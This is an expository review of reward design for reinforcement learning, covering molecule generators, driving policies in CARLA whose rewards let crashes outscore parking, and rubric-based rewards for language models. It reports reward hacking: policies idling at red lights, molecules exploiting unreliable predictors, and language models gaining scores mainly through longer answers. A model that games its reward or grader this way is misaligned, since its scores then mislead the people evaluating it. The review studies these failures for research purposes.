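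However, that chemist was simulated using a modified version of QED. Choung and colleagues later found that QED correlates only weakly with chemists' choices, so the simulation is a doubtful substitute for a real chemist.

A second experiment involved a real medicinal chemist, who co-wrote the paper. Starting from 10 molecules with known scores, the chemist rated 100 more from 1 to 5 for likely activity against DRD2. The system chose which molecules to show by balancing those with high predicted activity against those with uncertain predictions. It then used the ratings to build a new reward for REINVENT.

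Over three repetitions, the average predicted activity of the generated molecules rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but in another it did not improve because the initial examples were poor. The chemist found the best run's molecules easier to judge because more of them were active. All the activity scores came from a predictor trained on a large DRD2 dataset, so the molecules may be less active in a laboratory than predicted.

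### Designing only where predictions are reliable

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method that withholds the reward from molecules that differ too much from those the predictors were trained on. DyRAMO measures how similar two molecules are by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is $30/(40 + 50 - 30) = 30/60 = 0.5$.

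For each property $i$, let $v_i$ be the desirability of the predicted value, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ its weight. Let $s_i$ be the similarity between the new molecule and the closest one in that predictor's training data, and $\rho_i$ the lowest similarity allowed. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

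With the weighted geometric mean, good properties cannot easily make up for a bad one. For example, with equal weights, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43 and an ordinary average of 0.63.

Choosing the thresholds is difficult because high ones make the predictions more reliable but may leave no molecule close enough to every predictor's data. DyRAMO tries a set of thresholds, runs the design program, and rates the result on reliability and predicted quality. A search procedure then picks the next set. Three properties with 80 possible thresholds each give 512,000 combinations, and each search tried only 40.

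Yoshizawa and colleagues tested the method by searching for molecules that would inhibit EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, while also being metabolically stable (measured by how much of the compound remains after an hour) and able to cross membranes. The resulting thresholds were 0.66 for inhibition, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. With these thresholds, the program found molecules that had high predicted values and contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without them, the molecules it found also had high predicted values but looked nothing like known inhibitors.

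When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' data, DyRAMO still produced one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging because laboratory and clinical evidence already shows that gefitinib works. But DyRAMO rewards only molecules similar to one in the predictors' data, so compounds similar to gefitinib must have remained there. Yoshizawa and colleagues also describe removing the drugs only from the predictors' data, not from the 224,153 known molecules used to train the generator.

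The thresholds mainly address prediction errors, but they may also help with qualities that nobody measured. If the training molecules came from real laboratory tests, chemists had managed to make them, and a similar molecule is more likely to be stable and possible to make than one unlike any known structure. The thresholds also keep the program close to existing chemistry, where a project may find it harder to get a patent. Predictions for similar molecules can still be wrong, because a small change in structure sometimes causes a large change in activity. When Yoshizawa and colleagues increased the number of properties to 13, they had to accept mostly low thresholds.

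### Making and measuring the molecules

Zhou and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers favour properties that experiments can verify, and they cited two groups that had tested computer-designed molecules in the laboratory. Yoshizawa and colleagues report only predictions for the new EGFR designs, but they say that earlier experiments had validated molecules from the same generator. They suggest collecting new data or using physical simulations where the predictors are unreliable.

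The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that designs molecules, makes them with robots, measures them and uses the results in the next round. One of the properties it optimises is the octanol–water partition coefficient, whose logarithm is logP. Such a system can still optimise the wrong property even when measurements correct its predictions.

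Recent reviews therefore recommend several kinds of evidence. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) still lists reward exploitation as a risk for programs trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes six layers of evidence, from a structure's chemical correctness to its readiness for further development. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists "surrogate misalignment", meaning a score that does not reflect the real biological goal, among the persistent faults of programs that design molecules.

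## Driving policies rewarded by a weighted sum

Most engineers can drive, though few could judge an indemnity clause or a drug candidate. Anyone who designs a reward for an automated car knows that the car should reach its destination without hitting anything. Driving is therefore a good test of whether knowing how to do the work is enough to write a good reward function for it.

A driving policy chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake several times a second, and the reward function scores every step. Researchers usually calculate the score as a weighted sum of measurements such as progress, speed, comfort and position in the lane, with a penalty for a collision. The total over a whole trip is the trip's return, and training raises the average return. The team behind CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, used this reward in 2017:

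$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,\Delta s - 2\,\Delta o$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change since the last step. Here $d$ is the distance covered along the route in metres, $v$ the speed in km/h, $c$ the collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ the shares of the car on the pavement and in the opposite lane.

The weights have sensible signs, but the weight on damage is absurdly small. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) reports that damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car subtracts only 0.00002 points. The car gains that much by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre.

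### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues released a first version of their study in 2021. They gathered every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and added some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the resulting 19 papers for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

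They then applied eight "sanity checks". A reward function that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers; none of the 8 studied closely offered a guarantee |
| Preference order | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
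| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | A bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until training works | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
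| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, time step, discounting or conditions for ending a trip | 9 of 10 |

All eight teams had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied with how the policy drove. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one learning algorithm and to the short training runs used during design. Nobody knows what driving the same weights will produce in a longer run or a different setting.

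The number of missing attributes depends on their own list of what matters: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They admit that matching this list to the formulas is highly subjective. But some omissions have obvious consequences. If a reward function counts progress and ignores passengers, a policy can accelerate and brake harshly without being penalised for their discomfort.

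### A crash that pays better than parking

The test of preference order compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car. They could estimate the returns for 9 of the 10 reward functions, and 7 of those 9 gave the crash a higher return. The table lists four of the seven.

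| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chen and colleagues' roundabout task (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues' urban driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. It also adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward at every step, ten times a second, so a car driving at 60 km/h recovers those 100 points in less than two tenths of a second.

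The other two reward functions prefer parking to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each would accept. Let $G$ be the return of a trip and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

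At this point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash adds another half. If a full trip has length $L$, the distance per collision is

$$K = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L.$$

Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection deducts 0.01 points at every 0.2-second step, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 metres, a crossing time of 4 seconds and a limit of 20 seconds for a car that never moves.

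| Trip | Steps | Points for time | Other points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Then

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} = 0.835.$$

Crossing and staying parked therefore have the same expected return at a crash probability of 16.5%, or about one crash for every five successful crossings. That is a collision every $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 = 0.11$ kilometres. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view, and the time penalty then lowers the return for staying parked to −3. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even rate rises to more than one crash for every two successful crossings.

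The strictest of the nine reward functions belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per collision. (Knox and colleagues print its return for a crash as −515.71. Their formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 kilometres follows from that.)

The comparison starts from the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group. Multiplying that rate by 37 gives an estimate of the risk when such a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward. By these ratios, a drunk teenager crashes roughly every 2,000 kilometres and a sober teenager every 75,000.

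The comparison is rough. Police never hear about many of the minor collisions that a simulator would count, intersections are more dangerous than an average stretch of road, and Knox and colleagues had to guess several path lengths and speeds. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The same formula can be solved for the collision penalty that a designer should have chosen. A standard of 2,000 kilometres per collision is equivalent to about 100,000 crossings per collision in Isele and colleagues' task. Each crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of the 10 in their reward.

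### Knowing how to drive and knowing what a crash costs

The designers ranked a crash below a safe trip, as any driver could. But people learn almost nothing from driving about how often crashes happen, because most drivers have very few. A safety engineer would start with the rate of harm people will tolerate and calculate the penalty from it. The designers seem instead to have chosen a penalty that looked large next to the other numbers. They may also have overlooked how small rewards add up over hundreds of steps, a mistake that most of the specialists who trained an agent to find food and water on a grid also made.

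Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60. A designer can compare that with the cost of fuel or of a passenger's time.

Other outcomes are harder to put a value on. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court and sometimes prison. Late braking may frighten a passenger even if the car stops safely, but surveying passengers after every ride would annoy them. Regulators' measures don't solve the problem either. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. That figure doesn't account for how difficult the route was or what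 would have happened without the driver.

Even a reward for progress can miss differences that matter to passengers. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the reward is the share of the route completed, both average 50%. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, as would most people. Passengers know this preference, but the reward function doesn't include it.

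### Reward shaping

An untrained policy learns very little from a reward given only for arriving safely. Designers therefore use reward shaping, adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps. The papers that Knox and colleagues examined rewarded cars for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or not steering straight.

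Each of these is a rule of thumb about driving, and each has exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The one subtle loophole that Knox and colleagues found was in the racing game, whose designers reported that their cars did not take the best line through bends because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

A term for fuel costs can also conflict with safety, but people do pay for fuel, so if the term has the right weight, a policy that gives up something else to save fuel improves the overall outcome. Nobody wants a car to stay in the centre of its lane for its own sake, so a policy that gives up something valuable to stay there makes the outcome worse.

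Shaping can be safe. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method in which the designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the kilometres left to drive. Each step earns the change in $\Phi$. (If later rewards count for less, the new value shrinks by the same discount.) Over a trip, everything cancels except the first and last values:

$$\sum_t \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}}).$$

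If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every trip, including one that ends in a crash, all trips from the same starting point receive the same total shaping reward, so shaping cannot change which trip is best. Suppose the destination is 10 kilometres away and the car crashes after 5. It earns 5 points on the way and another 5 at the final step, when $\Phi$ goes from −5 to 0. A car that arrives also gets 10 points, as does one that stays parked until time runs out. If the designer instead gives one point per kilometre and omits the final adjustment, crashing after 5 kilometres earns 5 points more than staying parked.

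Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach, a widely used driving policy for CARLA whose shaped reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with those recommended by a set of hand-written rules. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at no risk. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably because the light might then turn red before it arrived.

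### How a car can learn to drive despite its reward

Many of these policies did learn to drive, which seems to count against the criticism. They learned partly because a collision usually ends the trip, so the car loses the reward from the rest of the route. All nine reward functions rank a completed trip above a crash. Training therefore discourages crashes in a policy that already drives, even if the explicit penalty is trivial.

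This protection is weaker than the full returns suggest. Most of the papers discounted later rewards, often by 1% per step. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts for almost nothing. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. Ending the trip also does not make the car wait when waiting is safer.

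A simulator can also hide a bad reward. Jaeger and colleagues discuss a system by Lu and colleagues whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under this reward is never to move. The system still learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers and because the simulator replayed recorded traffic, which ran into a car that stood still.

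Designers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large, it may correctly learn that not driving scores better than driving, and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this but answer that the penalty can start small and grow to its true value as the policy gets better. They leave it to others to show that this works.

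These systems were research prototypes that nobody meant to put on the road, and Knox and colleagues say they do not want to condemn the work. But other researchers copy reward functions. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the design by Toromanoff and colleagues, which gives 599 points for a crash and 25 for staying parked, became the dominant pattern for the best reinforcement learning systems in CARLA. Roach's reward derives from it.

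### Showing designers where their weights fail

If designers will tune weights by trial and error anyway, software could at least choose better trials. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat the designer's weights as evidence about what she wants, not as the final word. They assume that she has chosen weights that produce good driving in the scenarios she has seen so far. If $\tilde{w}$ are her weights and $w^*$ the right ones, the probability that she picks $\tilde{w}$ is

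$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_i R_{w^*}(\xi_i)\right).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the trip that the car makes in scenario $i$ under her weights, $R_{w^*}$ is the return of that trip under the right weights, and a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. The program uses this to work out which weights she might really want. It then shows her the scenario that should narrow down the possibilities most, and she revises her weights.

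He and Dragan tested the method on a simple task: merging a car into the left lane among traffic cones and other cars moving at constant speed. The reward had six terms. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in new scenarios than choosing random scenarios or the most crowded ones. One revealing scenario had only two other cars on the road, and the current weights led to a crash.

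They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the six terms, then designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing scenarios. He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The rewards designed with their method produced the fewest violations in new scenarios.

In the scenarios that the experts rated as the most serious failures, the car had broken none of the seven rules, but the experts could see that it had driven badly. In several, it had narrowly missed another vehicle. However, a designer cannot learn from watching trips one at a time whether the car will crash once in a thousand trips or once in a million, so this method doesn't supply the knowledge that the indifference test showed to be missing.

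### One main term instead of many

Jaeger and colleagues dealt with badly chosen weights by removing most of them. Their policy, CaRL, earns

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_k p_{k,t} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each $p_{k,t}$ is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit and less than 1 if it does not. A collision or another serious fault ends the trip, and $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. A car can earn no more than 100 points, so it gains nothing by waiting at lights.

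They measured the results by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. Larger updates make it practical to train on many simulators at once. With four times as much driving per update, the score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, because the policy settled into not driving on many routes. With the new reward, the score rose from 21 to 38. After some changes to the policy's inputs and network and a much longer training run, CaRL scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach and 7 for Jaeger and colleagues' reconstruction of Think2Drive, another recent system. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, though it had information about the coming scenarios that no real car would have.

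The simpler reward also fails the crash test. Its formula gives a car that crashes halfway $50 - 1 = 49$ points, a parked car 0 and a completed trip 100. $T$ would have to be about 200,000 for the reward to require 2,000 kilometres per collision on 1-kilometre routes. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep $T$ small so that a policy early in training isn't punished for setting off. They argue correctly that a perfect trip gets both the highest possible reward and the highest driving score, but real policies make mistakes, and the argument doesn't cover how the reward ranks imperfect ones. Route completion also has the fault that Knox and colleagues illustrated with the taxi that stops halfway.

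A weighted-sum reward worked better in the simulator nuPlan, which uses recorded real traffic and scores cars partly by a weighted sum of progress, distance from danger, speed and comfort. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other traffic followed its recording and 90.6 when it reacted to the car. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version on twice as much driving, with a reward that used nuPlan's own weights. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the best planner with hand-written rules. In CARLA the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a parked car gets full marks for speed, comfort and distance from danger. In nuPlan the car starts each run already moving, so it cannot avoid driving at first.

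All these results come from simulators that give the policy the exact position of everything, and Jaeger and colleagues have not tried CaRL in a real car. They had no data on what people find comfortable under CARLA's physics, so they set wide limits on acceleration and similar quantities. They warn that a passenger in a real car might find the ride uncomfortable.

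## Whether practitioners' criteria train better models

Most people who design rewards for driving can drive, yet they have still set the weights badly. Knowing the work does not guarantee a good reward function, but it may still improve one. The most direct test is to train copies of the same model on the same questions and change only who wrote the rubrics. Two studies from Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data, have done this. Both judged the results with language models and benchmarks rather than practitioners.

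### Human and machine rubrics for the same questions

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two sets of questions. The expert set had 1,864 questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Experts wrote both the questions and their rubrics, which averaged 18 criteria per question. The general set had 1,500 everyday requests, and human annotators wrote about 10 criteria for each. The researchers also repeated both runs with rubrics written by the language model o3-mini.

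The first four rows of the table are for models trained on the expert set, and the other five are for those trained on the general set. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the policy's answer. The last column gives results for a method that adds criteria to the human-written rubrics during training.

| Test | Untrained | Machine-written | Human-written | Human-written and extended |
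|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on experts' rubrics | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Win rate, expert questions | 31.9 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| Score on annotators' rubrics | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Win rate, general questions | 39.0 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
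| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics did better than machine-written ones on seven of the nine measures. But the test rubrics came from the same collections as the human-written training rubrics, which favours the human-written rubrics on the two rubric scores. On GSM8K and Arena-Hard, which have no such connection, their lead was under one point.

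The lead on AlpacaEval is less impressive after adjusting for length. AlpacaEval's judge tends to pick longer answers, so the adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long. Human-written rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate from 30.0 to 46.4, but the adjusted rate was 28.0, slightly below the untrained model's. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from longer answers, as with the medical checklists.

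The experts' advantage over o3-mini was also no larger than the annotators'. The experts led by 2.1 points on rubric score in science, while the annotators led by 2.2 points on everyday requests and had a larger advantage in win rate. This is weak evidence because the questions differ, but it gives no sign that expertise added anything beyond what careful non-experts could provide.

### Adding criteria during training

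Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria to a rubric as the policy changes. At each training step, the current policy writes eight answers to a question, and an earlier version of it writes eight more. The model o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria. The grader applies these along with the original ones before the optimiser updates the policy.

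The extended rubrics beat the fixed human-written ones in every row of the table, including AlpacaEval adjusted for length. Some of the new criteria would discourage padding, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". A fixed list of general requirements, which someone could write without knowing any chemistry, did about as well on the length-adjusted measure (30.3) when added to every human-written rubric.

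Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which an update would move the policy under the true reward, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction under the rubric. If the rubric's existing criteria and weights are right, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; S \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{omitted}} |w_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that an omitted criterion should have had and $S$ measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The less weight the rubric omits, the smaller the largest possible error in the update. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover the case in which a new criterion is wrong.

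Their example shows how that could happen. A question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a remark about the solubility of the resulting solid. The first addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues treat it as a good quality that the rubric overlooks. They treat the second as clutter. A model can detect that the two answers differ without knowing this, but identifying the error requires a chemist or at least a chemistry textbook.

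### Criteria from an expert's answer

The other study, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had a less favourable result for practitioners' rubrics. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics. In the three runs with rubrics, the judge read the rubric and gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10.

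| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than those trained on rubrics a language model wrote unaided, close to the 2.1-point difference on Rezaei and colleagues' science questions. But when the language model could read a reference answer, training on its rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than training on the physicians'. Gunjal and colleagues reasonably call these two results comparable, but this is still surprising because the test used physicians' rubrics and should have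 favoured a model trained on them.

This doesn't make practitioners unnecessary, because the reference answers still supplied human expertise. But it suggests that a physician could contribute by writing or approving a good answer and leave a model to divide it into criteria. An answer also contains decisions that its author might not think to list. In the earlier example of a woman in labour, a physician would leave the McRoberts manoeuvre out of his answer even if he didn't think to write a criterion against it. But a model reading his answer might not notice the omission.

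Imitating the expert answers directly gave the worst result. Physicians writing without AI had scored only 0.13 on HealthBench, so a policy that copies their style would probably score badly even if patients preferred its answers. The same weakness affects all six results in the table, because a higher HealthBench score can reflect either better medicine or just more of the items on its checklists.

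### Machine rubrics that agree with experts

Practitioners' rubrics are expensive, so several groups have tried to make generated rubrics more like them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt from Handshake AI, another company that supplies human experts to AI developers.

Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics for a question and tests them on answers from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion $c$ it calculates

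$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model's answers} - \text{pass rate of the weak model's answers}.$$

It keeps the draft with the highest average $e$, adds criteria for whatever that draft misses, and then removes any criterion with $e$ below −0.10. It also removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

To find missing criteria, Rubricon has a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to catch. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists the faults in each answer, and the faults become new criteria. In the first round, this step brought the largest single improvement in agreement with experts' rubrics. That fits the earlier finding that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than the ways it can fail.

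Using $e$ assumes that the strong model's answers are better in every respect that matters. Suppose a criterion requires a short answer, and 40% of the strong model's answers meet it, compared with 67% of the weak model's. Then $e = -0.27$ and Rubricon deletes the criterion, though a family physician who wants the answer stated first and fewer tests ordered might have kept it.

Tkachenko and colleagues had eight models, some of them newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, answer questions from four benchmarks. They ranked the answers by the generated rubric and by the experts' rubric. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428, and was 0.388 on HealthBench and 0.516 on PRBench. The best rival method, RRD, averaged 0.393. These correlations are modest but hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts' rubrics for the same question would agree.

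They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions and tested it on 500 others. With Rubricon's rubrics, the final score on physicians' rubrics was 4.5% higher than with RRD's, a difference of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427) on a scale with a maximum of 1. However, they didn't train a copy on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment compares two machine methods and doesn't show whether either can replace a physician.

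Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry questions because some of the experts' criteria were vague and others demanded inconsistent numerical precision. Such faults would also weaken a training signal, so when human-written rubrics do worse in a comparison, the cause may be careless writing as much as a lack of useful knowledge.

### Criteria taken from research papers

Published work is another source of expertise, and using it doesn't require paying its authors. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta used papers to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan research. A language model extracted the research problem from each paper and wrote a rubric for judging plans to solve it. A second model chose the ten best criteria. The machine learning part of the training set had 6,872 problems, each from a different conference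 paper.

The checker was a frozen copy of the model before training. It was given the rubric, while the policy was given only the problem. The checker counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, which ruled out faults such as vague proposals, overlooked flaws and needlessly expensive steps. A plan therefore earns nothing on a presence criterion for mentioning the right subject if the passage contains a flaw that the checker can detect.

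In early runs, the plans became much longer, so Goel and colleagues limited the length of the final plan but not of the policy's reasoning beforehand.

Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and reviewing rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the problems, and approved 84% of the extracted rubric items. This is better evidence of improvement than a rubric score, because people who do research judged the plans directly. The medical policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment lost most of the comparisons made without a rubric. The length limit and the search for flaws may explain why the trained planning model did not, though the tasks and judges also differed.

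Goel and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with ones that researchers had written for the purpose. The criteria in their rubrics may also favour the solution in the paper. One problem asks for a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and one criterion requires the method to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions. A sound plan with a different stopping rule could lose the point, just as a correct patch can fail because its author gave a function a different name.

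### Expert writing as the standard

A later study from Meta, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the usual graders can recognise expert work. The researchers took good academic papers, removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. With no rubric, the judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard machine-written rubric, they preferred the model's section every time.

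The standard rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A replacement that summarised the whole paper could therefore meet more criteria than the original, whose author had deliberately left things out. Such rubrics favour a section that mentions more things even when the two are similar in length, so length can't be the explanation.

Their remedy is called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. It assumes that the expert's section is better and looks for rubrics that score it higher:

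1. One model writes rubrics by following a general set of instructions, and a judge applies them to the expert's section and a model's replacement.
2. A second model reads the instructions, the average difference between the two scores, and the cases in which the replacement won. It then revises the instructions to widen the difference in the expert's favour, with an order to rely on "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
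3. Once the rubrics favour the experts, the optimiser trains the writing model on them.
4. The whole process begins again with the improved writer, and stops when no new rubric can tell its work from the experts'.

An early trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for learning and five for checking. On the checking papers, the experts' sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points below the model's. They first scored higher than the model's in the fourth round of revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points in the fifth. Most of the change came from the model's average, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

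A rubric that separates experts' writing from a model's does not necessarily measure quality. If the model often begins paragraphs in the same way, a criterion penalising those openings would widen the score gap even if they do readers no harm. Testing the rubric on new papers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would have the same habit there. The instruction to avoid superficial features helps only if the second model can recognise them. The learned rubrics also ranked the experts above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a partial safeguard.

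Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on an earlier account of the work, describes the training results. Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. After two rounds, the model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics, where the human originals score 10. The same method raised its scores from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 on the Wikipedia task without this training.

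People made 38 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained models. The researchers, judging sections written for their own papers, preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons, and readers of the stories preferred it in 19 of 20. These results are too one-sided to be luck, and an author is well placed to judge an introduction to her own paper. But the researchers had also developed the method and might have recognised the style it produces. The comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement came from aligning the rubrics with experts, because the other model had no training.

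### When experts prefer the machine's work

RL-XAR depends on the expert's version being better, which isn't always true. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) describes how Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard tested peer reviews. They run a service that pays academics to review draft papers, and they had expected to find a good case for human reviewers. They took 134 of the service's reviews and had Claude Opus review the same papers.

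GPT-5.5 preferred the machine's review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals read ten of the pairs and preferred the machine's review in 87% of their judgements (26 out of 30, if each editor read all ten). The sample is small and the study has not yet been peer reviewed, but its authors had a professional interest in the opposite result.

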